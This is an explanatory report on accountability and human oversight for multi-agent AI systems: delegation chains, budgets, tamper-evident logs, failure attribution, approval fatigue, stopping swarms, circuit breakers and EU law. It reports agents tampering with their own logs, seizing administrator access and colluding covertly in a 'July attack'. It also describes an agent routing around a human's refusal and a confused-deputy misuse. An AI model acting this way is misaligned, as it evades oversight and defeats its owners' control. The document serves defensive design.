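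| Step | Identity | Mandate, limits and expiry | Instruction received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The shop, through its marketing manager | The manager's job: up to £2,000 a month | None, since the task starts here | Grant 1, to the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Agent instance 1 | Grant 1: £500, photographs only, until Friday | "Get new photos for the 20 lamp pages" | Grants 2 to 21, to the sub-agents |
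| Sub-agent | Agent instance 15 | Grant 15: £25, one editing service, until 6 pm Tuesday | "Retouch the photos on page 14" | A request to pay £20 |
| Tool | The shop's payment program | Pays only under a valid grant | "Pay £20 under grant 15" | Payment made, with a receipt number |

The receipt can be traced through grant 15 and then grant 1 to the manager. Each agent instance needs its own identity because all 20 sub-agents may run on the same model with nearly the same instructions.

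Reid and colleagues describe three situations in which finding the agent does not identify its owner. The sub-agents may share one account, "marketing-bot", with other agents and two managers. One agent may serve several employees without any record of who requested which task. Or the shop may have given every agent an identity without linking those identities to people.

The agents must not be able to write to these records, since some agents in the July attack tampered with the logs of their own actions. The payment program should therefore record the payment, and the software that passes text to and from the model should record what each agent received and produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of failures, collected logs this way. A program between the agents and the model captured every request and response without changes to the agents.

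An agent that gains administrator access, as some did in July, might still reach the log. A hash chain makes changes visible. Each entry gets a short fingerprint, or hash, calculated from its own text and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the fingerprints, so the shop has to keep copies of recent ones elsewhere, such as with its auditor.

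A hash chain can't show that an entry is true. If a sub-agent writes "the manager approved this", the log proves only that the sub-agent wrote those words. A file's origin can matter as much as its contents. In the AI Village, a record of who created the empty contact list, and on what evidence, would have distinguished that list from a real one.

### Passing on part of an agent's authority

A sub-agent's authority must be a subset of its parent's. If the orchestrator may pay three photo services and edit 20 pages until Friday, it can let a sub-agent pay one service and edit one page until Tuesday. It can't let the sub-agent edit the checkout page, which isn't one of the 20, or work until Saturday. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal that reports no experiments, adds that a sub-agent should get only the authority its part of the task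 requires. An attacker who takes over one sub-agent then gains little. The proposal also treats the right to delegate as a separate permission, which a parent can withhold.

They suggest enforcing this with tokens modelled on macaroons, an existing kind of digital pass. Anyone holding a macaroon can add a restriction, but nobody can remove one. Each restriction produces a new signature from the old one:

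new signature = F(old signature, new restriction)

The function F is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The orchestrator gives the sub-agent the list of restrictions and only the latest signature. The service that issued the original pass holds the secret key behind the first signature, so it can recalculate the whole series. If the sub-agent has deleted "page 14 only" from the list, the result won't match the signature it was given.

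The subset rule limits the permissions an agent can pass on, but not what it can ask other agents to do. The photo sub-agent doesn't have permission to delete pages, but the catalogue agent does, so the sub-agent may get it to delete one. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

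The remedy is to check authority at every sensitive action. The catalogue agent's request to delete the page would have to include the grant of the agent that asked for the deletion, and the software would refuse unless both agents' grants allowed it. Checking the whole chain each time also lets the manager withdraw authority during a task. When the manager cancels grant 1, grants 2 to 21 stop working too.

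### Permissions can be copied, but budgets must be divided

Now suppose the orchestrator gives its 20 sub-agents £50 each instead of £25. Each grant is within the orchestrator's £500, so a check that compares each sub-agent's limit with its parent's passes all 20. But the total is £1,000, twice what the manager authorised. Copying permission to read the lamp pages doesn't enlarge it, but 20 copies of a spending limit allow 20 times the spending. A macaroon has the same weakness, since two agents with copies of a £25 pass could each spend £25.

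The rule for budgets therefore has to cover the sum:

parent's own spending + all sub-agents' budgets ≤ parent's budget

An orchestrator with £500 that keeps £40 for itself can give each of its 20 sub-agents £23. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments by agents, reserves each sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget. If each limit were £50, the tenth grant would use up the £500 and the software would refuse the eleventh. The design also requires a human to sign for every new sub-agent, which is tedious for 20 and impractical for thousands.

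*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) instead checks the sums for the whole team before any model runs. The check visits each agent and each link once, so it stays quick for large teams, but the owner must know the team's structure beforehand.

Dividing a budget correctly doesn't ensure that agents stay within their shares. *Agent Contracts* (2026) reports a test in which three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. Their budgets never added up to more than the parent's total, yet one agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the software halted it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that this software checks usage between actions, so a single model call can exceed the budget before anyone knows how many tokens it used. An owner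 can prevent this by capping the length of each response and, before each call, reserving the most tokens it could use.

The shop's software should hold the only balance. If "£25 left" is just a number in an agent's notes, an agent that restarts from an old copy may spend the money twice. The software should also return whatever a finished sub-agent hasn't used, so the £5 left over from page 14 can go towards another page.

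### What outsiders can verify

The shop's payment program can look up grant 15 in the shop's own records, but the photo-editing service can't, so it needs evidence it can check without access to those records. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that the service should be able to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

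Their design uses three tokens, which are small signed files. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary web login. The second identifies the agent, building on earlier proposals by Alan Chan and co-authors for identifying individual agent instances. This second token can list the agent's limitations. In an imagined example, a doctor's agent that can read only text makes a diagnosis without watching a video in the patient's record. If the token had listed this limitation, the medical portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

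The third token, signed by the user, connects the other two. It contains their fingerprints, the limits of the delegation, an expiry time and an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn it. A sample in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a similar proposal, gives an email assistant permission for 24 hours to read and draft emails and view a calendar, but not to send emails.

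Identity and permission must be separate because they last for different lengths of time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, a temporary right to act. If a shop's sub-agent has the right to spend money until 6 pm on Tuesday, the shop is still responsible afterwards for what the sub-agent bought.

Two Google protocols cover other parts of the exchange. In one, Agent2Agent, agents find one another through agent cards, which list what an agent can do and what it charges. A card helps the shop's agent choose an editing service, but it doesn't prove that anyone authorised a particular job. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the protocol has no standard place for a chain of signatures, and a task counts as complete when the other agent marks it complete.

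The Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, signed statements that authorise an agent to spend money on someone's behalf. A mandate for £25 caps the shop's loss and gives the editing service evidence that the shop agreed to pay. It doesn't show that the photographs are any good, and the protocol has no built-in way to hold the money until they arrive or to recover it afterwards.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the manager understood what she signed. South and colleagues propose that she describe the limits in plain language, a model translate them into exact access rules, and she check those rules before they take effect. They leave the reliability of the translation for later research.

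### What companies can use now

Most online services delegate access through OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets, for example, a calendar app read your flight bookings. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth fits agents badly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from that person to a single application. A sub-agent may act hours after the person consented, and several delegations away from them.

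Companies that use OAuth unchanged tend to make one of two poor choices. They let agents use an employee's own token, so the service's log records every payment as the employee's, or they give agents a permanent key with broad access. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, has a better method that exchanges the employee's token for one issued to an agent acting on the employee's behalf. But as of April 2026, no widely used token carried a chain of delegation that outsiders could verify, and an Internet Engineering Task Force draft standard was at an early stage.

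Reid and colleagues are more optimistic and say that mature standards can already link agents to accountable owners. The two accounts are compatible because Reid and colleagues describe a company that controls all its own agents. The shop can trace the £20 payment today with its own database, but the editing service would struggle to trace the order if it had passed through agents at three companies.

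### Finding the step that went wrong

The chain of grants shows who authorised an action, but not which step caused a failure. Suppose the payment was in order but page 14 now shows the wrong lamp. The orchestrator may have given the wrong page number, the sub-agent may have chosen the wrong file, or an agent assigned to check the page may have missed the error.

Chen and colleagues tested how well language models can trace a failure to its source. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each run, experts marked the responsible agent or component and the decisive step, meaning the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a checking agent should have caught an earlier mistake, they marked the failed check as the decisive step. The models then had to find the same agent and step in the logs.

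| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the system's description and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Only what each agent produced | 54% | 17% |

This is good evidence for recording the instructions and messages each agent receives, as well as its actions. But the log will then contain a lot of customer data, which the shop must protect.

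The models in these tests were also given the correct answer to the task. Without it, they found the right agent 59% of the time and the right step 26% of the time. Rerunning the system from suspect steps raised the best step score slightly, from 30% to 33%. The experts' initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Newer models still often fail to find the step where a run went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models on long agent runs. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. That could still save an investigator a lot of reading, since about half the time the fault would be among the seven steps centered on the model's answer, in a run of hundreds.

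Some of these scores may be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on one set of tests, a simple program that read one message at a time did as well as GPT-4.1. The program was better at finding errors planted by researchers and worse at finding the agents' natural mistakes, so its score depended on the mix of the two. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that tests can also make models look worse than they are, because a failure may have several defensible causes and most tests accept only one.

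I would use these tools to decide where to start reading, but not to remove an agent or lower its reputation. Even when given a full record and the correct answer, the models misidentified the agent at fault a third of the time.

### Harm without a faulty agent

Sometimes there is no decisive step to find. Suppose the shop buys a lamp for £65 and sells it for £100. One agent cuts the price by 10% to match a competitor, another runs a 20% sale, and a third sends regular customers a 15% voucher. Each discount is within its agent's limits, but a regular customer pays

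£100 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = £61.20

and the shop loses £3.80 on every lamp.

An obvious test is to remove each discount in turn and see whether the loss disappears, but this can make every agent responsible or none. The customer pays £68 without the price match, £76.50 without the sale and £72 without the voucher. The shop makes a profit in each case, so all three agents are responsible by this test. If a fourth agent adds a 25% clearance discount, the price falls to £45.90. Removing any one discount still leaves the price below £65, so no agent is responsible by the same test, although the loss is larger.

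Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that the shop can attribute the outcome only to the agents as a group. Better logs would show how the discounts combined, but they wouldn't identify one agent as responsible. The useful response is to add a rule that the checkout never sells a lamp below cost, and somebody has to be responsible for adding it.

### Who must answer for it

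Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, distinguish causing an outcome from being accountable for it. Accountability is a relationship in which one party can require another to explain what happened, judge the explanation and demand a remedy. In their example, a bus passenger leaves an empty seat between two strangers, who meet and later marry. The passenger helped cause the marriage but doesn't have to answer for it.

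The shop can therefore decide who is accountable for lamp prices before anything goes wrong, without having to find a faulty agent. That person needs real control over the pricing agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding a human to the chain just to take the blame.

When the work involves several companies, they propose that each party answer for those it hired. If the editing service passes the photographs to a subcontractor's agent that ruins them, the shop complains to the service, which can pursue the subcontractor. In a long chain, they would require an agent at certain points either to accept responsibility for everything further down or to stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so its acceptance would have to bind its owner. Whether a court would enforce that is a separate question.

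Cranefield and Oren divide the process into three phases. The accountable party gives an account, the other side questions it, and a judgement follows. The remedy may be to correct the error, compensate those it harmed, penalise whoever was responsible or prevent a repeat. The shop might replace the wrong photograph on page 14, refund customers who bought the wrong lamp and have a second agent compare each picture with its product.

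A fictional earthquake illustrates this. A robot delivering supplies gives way to another that is rescuing casualties, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why the robot didn't request a new aerial survey. It answers that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. Both robots had followed their rules, so the operator lowers the limit to one hour and sends a large drone with the supplies.

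Cranefield and Oren want agents to be able to take part in such exchanges. But a language model's explanation doesn't always match what produced its behaviour, so the operator would need to check the robot's answer against the log.

In the story, the operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later, several of them stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a technician about the likely effects. Because the drones were following the operator's order, the operator is held responsible, and anyone who wants to reduce maintenance must now consult a technician first.

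## Human approval, escalation and stopping a swarm

Holding a person responsible for a group of agents is fair only if that person can control the group. The person can approve an action before it happens, supervise the agents and step in when necessary, or review their work afterwards. The right choice depends on whether the action is reversible, how much harm a mistake would do and how long the action can wait.

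| Action | Can the shop undo it? | How long can it wait? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a product page | Yes | Days | Review a sample afterwards |
| Change 500 prices | Yes, except for lamps already sold | Minutes | Supervise, and release the changes in batches |
| Email every customer | No | Hours | Approve beforehand |
| Refuse a suspicious card payment | Only if the customer tries again | Seconds | Let software decide, and review the same day |

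The card payment shows that some actions are too fast for a person to approve, even when a mistake is costly. Supervisors also need time to intervene. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that research on people who supervise remote systems consistently finds the time available to intervene to be among the best predictors of whether they succeed, often mattering more than their experience.

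*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise for medium-risk actions, in which the software notifies the user and waits perhaps 30 seconds before finalizing the action. Because silence counts as consent, the delay is a safeguard only while somebody is watching the screen.

An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, after which the agent continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. A manager who refuses an agent's order to a supplier should therefore be able to block the supplier as well as that order.

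### How many decisions a team can make

Suppose the shop has grown to 1,000 agents, each taking 20 consequential actions an hour. Its software escalates 1% of those actions to a person, and each decision takes three minutes.

- decisions: 1,000 × 20 × 0.01 = 200 an hour
- reviewers: 200 × 3 minutes / 60 minutes = 10

Ten reviewers can keep up only if they never pause and requests arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and some decisions take longer than others, the queue for ten reviewers tends to keep growing. In that case, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes with eleven reviewers and 40 seconds with twelve.

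If the escalation rate doubles to 2%, 400 requests arrive each hour and ten reviewers still clear 200.

| Hours since the rate doubled | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 800 | 4 hours |
| 8 | 1,600 | 8 hours |

The shop can hire ten more reviewers or halve the agents' pace. If it does neither, the reviewers may start deciding in 90 seconds instead of three minutes. That would halve the scrutiny without anyone having chosen to, and the queue would still look normal. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking both the length of the queue and the time spent on each decision. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

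Requests can also arrive in bursts, because agents running on the same model tend to run into the same problem at the same time. If an error in the supplier list makes all 1,000 agents ask for help at once, ten reviewers need five hours to answer the same question 1,000 times. Software can group the requests so that a person answers only once, but a wrong answer then affects all 1,000 agents.

### How carefully people review

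*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier period to 36.8% in the later one. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews, ordered by experience. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

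Habituation fits these results well, but the study doesn't prove it. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, so they can't rule out that reviewers had learned it was good. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue was longer rather than because reviewers read more closely.

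Requests to approve single commands get even less scrutiny. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, but when Anthropic planted dangerous ones in a test, people caught only 13.6%, which suggests that many users approve by habit. According to Hyrax, a blog that discusses the test, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

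At those rates, a checker that escalates every dangerous action to a tired reviewer stops 5% of them. A checker that escalates only half of them, but makes so few escalations overall that the reviewer stays fresh, stops 8.5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument, treating human attention as a budget that each escalation uses up.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans agents propose, and infers that users read plans more carefully than single commands. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. Even so, asking a person to approve one plan instead of each of its 50 steps seems a better use of their attention, if software stops the agent from departing from the plan.

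Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to make a sound decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with how users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example naming a script without showing what it would do.

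In a user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when the approval prompt showed the agent's earlier actions. Most of the improvement came from showing these actions. Also stating the consequence ("this email would send customer addresses to a supplier") seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further and speed up decisions, but the size of the effect was very uncertain. Reviewers who saw the consequence also approved slightly fewer harmless requests. The study used equal numbers of harmless and malicious requests, whereas a real reviewer may see hundreds of harmless ones in a row.

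*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers took shortcuts when reviewing agents' work afterwards. They skimmed the output, treated the plan as a guide to what the agent had done, and assumed the code was correct if it passed the tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when an agent departs from its plan or its code passes a faulty test.

### The reduced-supervision paradox

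An agent is more useful when nobody has to watch it, but someone must still be able to stop it, check its work and repair its mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this the reduced-supervision paradox. As people watch less, accountability depends more on the software around the model. If that software only records what happened, the user may learn of a mistake too late to prevent it.

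They examined how well public sources describe such controls, using 46 research papers and 17 other items, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher judged whether each source described a given control clearly, partly, unclearly or not at all. A vague promise of human review didn't count as a clear checkpoint, and retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery.

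| Control | Sources that describe it clearly | Clearly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 of 63 | 55 |
| Logs or other traces | 37 | 60 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 46 |
| A check independent of the agent | 4 | 40 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 40 |
| A way for affected people to challenge the action | 1 | 29 |

The gap between recording actions and controlling them is huge in the first column but much smaller in the second, so its size depends heavily on where one person drew the line between "clearly" and "partly". The sample also wasn't representative, since Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with detailed descriptions. They stress that companies may have unpublished controls. The study supports a complaint about public documentation, but it can't show how many deployed agents lack a working checkpoint.

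Their advice on where to place checkpoints is still useful. Asking a user to approve every click defeats the purpose of delegating, and asking after a payment is too late. An agent booking a flight should pause just before the purchase and show the itinerary, the travellers, the final price and the refund terms. If the ticket is non-refundable, the check should be stricter. Someone also has to give the other travellers a way to challenge the booking, because they never instructed the agent and can't see its log.

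### Stopping a swarm step by step

Suppose an orchestrator and 40 sub-agents are ordering Christmas stock from last year's price list, and the manager wants to stop them. To halt an agent, the software that runs it stops calling the model and rejects any tool calls the model has already produced. Messaging the agent to stop is less reliable, because it may not obey. The software must also cancel orders that are waiting for approval, or another manager could approve one later.

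To stop a swarm, the software should first block new sub-agents, or the orchestrator might replace each one that stops. It should then shut down the orchestrator and every agent below it. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass the shutdown signal to its sub-agents, which can otherwise keep running unnoticed. But a crashed orchestrator can't pass on a signal, so separate software should keep a list of which agent started which and stop each one directly. A time limit on every agent stops any that the list misses.

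A list of parents and sub-agents doesn't cover groups that agents form on their own. OpenAI had started the agents in the July attack separately, and they found one another through a shared service. To stop such a group, the owner also has to close the shared service or cut off access to it, which interrupts unrelated agents.

The shop should next revoke the agents' credentials, in case an overlooked process is still running. If money is already leaving the account, this step should come first, because disabling one payment password can block all 41 agents at once. Reid and colleagues add that withdrawing a permission during a task must interrupt the agent. But some services accept a digital pass until it expires, without checking whether the owner has revoked it, so a pass valid for eight hours could keep working for up to eight hours after the shutdown.

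The shop should copy the agents' contexts, logs and files before deleting anything, so that it can investigate. It should also keep other agents from reading the stopped agents' notes, because stopping an agent doesn't remove the information it has already shared. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents in the July attack that accepted the end of their own runs in order to pass information to the rest.

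The shop still has to deal with the unfinished work. It can delete orders it hasn't sent and cancel sent orders if the supplier still allows it. It has to pay for the rest, release any locks the agents held and hand urgent orders to a person. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollback may not work once agents have taken irreversible actions, so final-sale orders need approval beforehand even if the shop has a stop button.

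A reviewer who sees something wrong needs the authority to stop the agents as well as to refuse their requests. Restarting them should require more care than stopping them. If the agents were ordering from a faulty price list, for example, the manager should correct the list, start a few agents, check their orders and only then start the others.

### Circuit breakers

A person may take minutes to notice a problem, or a whole weekend. A circuit breaker is software that slows or stops agents when a measurement passes a limit. A faulty agent that repeats a 50p model call six times a minute would spend £180 an hour, or £11,340 between 6 pm on Friday and 9 am on Monday. A circuit breaker with a £50 spending limit would stop it after about 17 minutes. Lind, a commentator, claims in *Agent Sprawl and the Loss of Agency* that unmonitored systems stuck redoing their work have run up multi-million-dollar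 bills within weeks, but this figure is not audited.

A rate limit can stop an agent that normally sends 20 emails an hour and suddenly sends 500. Reid and colleagues also recommend limits on the number of sub-agents running at once. As with delegated budgets, the swarm needs a limit on its total spending.

Error limits are harder to set. Suppose 5% of a healthy agent's actions fail at random, and the breaker trips if at least three of the agent's last ten actions failed. A healthy agent has about a 1.2% chance of tripping it in any ten actions. If the software checks each agent after every ten actions, 1,000 agents taking 20 actions an hour would produce about 23 false stops an hour.

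Requiring 15 failures in 50 actions keeps the threshold at 30% but nearly eliminates these false stops. However, at 20 actions an hour, an agent takes two and a half hours to complete 50. The shop therefore also needs to measure errors across the whole swarm, with a different limit. The swarm completes 50 actions in about nine seconds, so this second measurement would detect a failed payment service quickly, but it would miss a single faulty agent among 999 healthy ones.

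A false stop can do damage. A sudden rise in orders may come from malfunctioning agents or from a successful Christmas sale. If the breaker stops all the agents, customers may have paid for lamps that no agent will dispatch. Repeated false stops also tempt staff to raise the limit until it no longer protects anything. The breaker should therefore start with the mildest useful response, such as halving the rate or requiring approval for large orders, and stop everything only when continuing would be worse than stopping. Stopping an agent that controls the temperature of a cold store may itself be dangerous, so the breaker should hand control to a simple thermostat.

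### Whether a swarm can be too large

In calling for a ban on large swarms and a limit of about ten agents, Davenport assumes that people, rather than other agents, must do the monitoring. He acknowledges that a Google DeepMind paper he admires relies on agents to monitor one another, but notes that the paper treats this as an unsolved problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) partly supports his view, arguing that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they watch and that identifying a problem doesn't prevent it.

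The alternative is supervision by exception, in which software handles routine actions within fixed limits and people see only unusual or serious cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's argument for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions. In the TechRadar article *Forget the AI apocalypse, businesses face a real risk in agent sprawl*, a software company's product chief says the problem is uncontrolled creation of agents rather than their number. He and the companies that sell agents have a commercial interest in that view.

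*The CASE Framework* (2026) turns the idea into a condition for deployment:

human capacity × gain from filters and summaries ≥ variety of the agents' behaviour

It would forbid deployment whenever the left side is smaller than the right. The gain is hard to measure, and an optimistic estimate can make almost any swarm pass.

A simpler calculation explains why the two sides arrive at such different numbers. Danjou's *The human is the new bottleneck* focuses on how long an agent can work usefully without attention and how long a person needs each time it hands work back. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly the number of agents one person can serve. If agents need three minutes of attention every half hour, one person can serve ten, which is about Davenport's limit. In the shop's example, each agent escalates once every five hours, so one reviewer can serve 100. But this counts only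 the requests a person can answer. An agent can also be wrong for the whole five hours it works alone, and the reviewer never sees a harmful action that the software fails to escalate.

An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary, but he reviews each step when the work affects other teams. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users moving towards supervision, approving fewer individual steps but interrupting more often. According to the summary site jc-aiwiki, as users gained experience, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from 20% to over 40%, and the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. This evidence doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed, so it doesn't settle how closely people should supervise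 agents.

Robots offer a closer comparison in size. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, ten times Davenport's number, but the person's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

The July attack counts against both positions. OpenAI's monitoring did not detect hundreds of agents working together, which was the exception it needed to catch. A ban on large swarms might not have applied, because OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. A workable limit would have to count every agent that can affect another through a shared service, whatever its owner intended.

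A fair test would have reviewers oversee groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents for several weeks, with the same filters and automatic limits. Researchers would plant rare harmful actions, including some made up of individually permitted steps, and measure how many the reviewers stopped, how quickly, and how much legitimate work they blocked. Some runs should keep the number of escalations constant as the group grows. If reviewers still miss more harm in larger groups during those runs, a limit on group size makes sense. The limit should instead apply to each reviewer's workload if they do worse only when escalations increase.

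Researchers should also compare one connected group of 1,000 agents with 100 separate groups of ten, to find out whether the danger comes from the number of agents or the links between them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no one yet knows how many agents an expert can reliably oversee, and that the number depends on the field. If the shop knew how many agents could safely reword its product pages, it would still know little about how many could safely move its money.

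## Laws, standards and agents that belong to different owners

The web shop can halt its own agents' software and revoke their credentials, but it can't do either to someone else's agent. If its purchasing agent's negotiation with a supplier's agent goes wrong, the shop can withdraw its own agent, but it can't halt the supplier's agent, read its logs or see its instructions. The supplier has no such control over the shop's agent either, so nobody can stop or inspect both agents.

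Mistakes are also harder to reverse when agents belong to different owners. Reid and colleagues imagine a company whose agent may spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The manager could cancel the order if the seller were another department, but because it is another company, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

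The buyer on its own could have prevented this by having its software check the limit again just before the agent agreed. But only the marketplace can give every buyer a cooling-off period in which to cancel.

### Controls that pass to a platform

When companies bring their agents into a marketplace on agreed terms, some controls are written into the contract they sign and others are built into the software they share. Reid and colleagues compare this to air travel. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets common rules. No equivalent body sets common rules for agents on the open internet.

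The table summarises who can do what in each setting.

| Task | A company's own swarm | Shared marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | The company stops them all | Each company stops its own, and the marketplace can suspend any of them from trading | No one can stop them all |
| Find an agent's owner | The company checks its records | The marketplace runs an identity system | Others can find out only if the owner volunteers it |
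| Reconstruct an incident | The company reads its logs | The companies join their signed records | Investigators rely on whatever companies keep and share |
| Test the whole group | The company runs the test | The agreement requires joint tests | A company can only simulate the strangers its agent may meet |
| Detect collusion | The company monitors its agents | The marketplace monitors prices and bids | No one does by default |

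A company may have little reason to check its own agents for collusion, because it profits when they collude. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36%, although the algorithms had no way to communicate. These weren't language models, but a language model could also learn that price cuts start price wars. A seller that checked its own agent for collusion would give up profits that its rivals kept. The marketplace therefore has to require every seller to run this check, and watch for matching price rises itself.

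Companies can sometimes share monitoring without revealing their data. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks worked together to detect fraud by sharing patterns instead of customer records.

A marketplace can also slow down every agent's orders. Suppose 10,000 customers use agents to find the cheapest lamp. When one shop cuts its price by £1, the agents all order from it at once. The shop runs short and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next seller, where the same thing happens. A short compulsory delay before each order would give sellers time to respond. Stock exchanges already pause trading in a crash, which they can do because the trades pass through them. But if the agents are buying from 50 separate websites, each site can delay only its own orders.

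### Controls that fall to no one

On the open internet, nobody runs some of these controls. Standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but Reid and colleagues report that no widely trusted body issues the proofs. They draw a comparison with websites, which can get certificates from a free service called Let's Encrypt. Browsers use these certificates to check that they have reached the right site. Nobody has the authority or the funding to do the same for agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body could do it, but report that none has taken on the job.

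Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. A reputation system based on recommendations there could count one person's agents as many independent customers.

An emergency stop across several platforms poses both a technical and a legal problem. Software registries can already withdraw a faulty release, and financial markets have circuit breakers. But an operator who halted agents on many platforms at once would also interrupt companies that had done nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection that operator would have. A standards body could define the stop signal, but only a law could protect the operator from being sued for using it.

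Private networks may fill part of the gap. Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop, its bank and the bank that issued the card can each see that an agent made the payment. This works because all of them already belong to Mastercard's network, and it covers only payments.

A company that can't rely on outside controls can still limit its own risk. The web shop could let its customer-service agent answer questions from strangers' agents about lamps and delivery times, but give it no power to change accounts. The agent would be less useful, but a hostile visitor could do little harm through it.

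### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties relevant to these problems. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education and credit assessment. An agent that rewords product pages would not normally be high-risk, but one that the shop used to choose between job applicants would be.

The duty of human oversight begins with the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure,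 so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that deployers must keep logs for at least six months and notify providers of risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

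None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028.

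Article 14 would support several arrangements a swarm needs, especially a tested way to stop it. It sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee, and it requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since the people in Anthropic's test missed most of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve.

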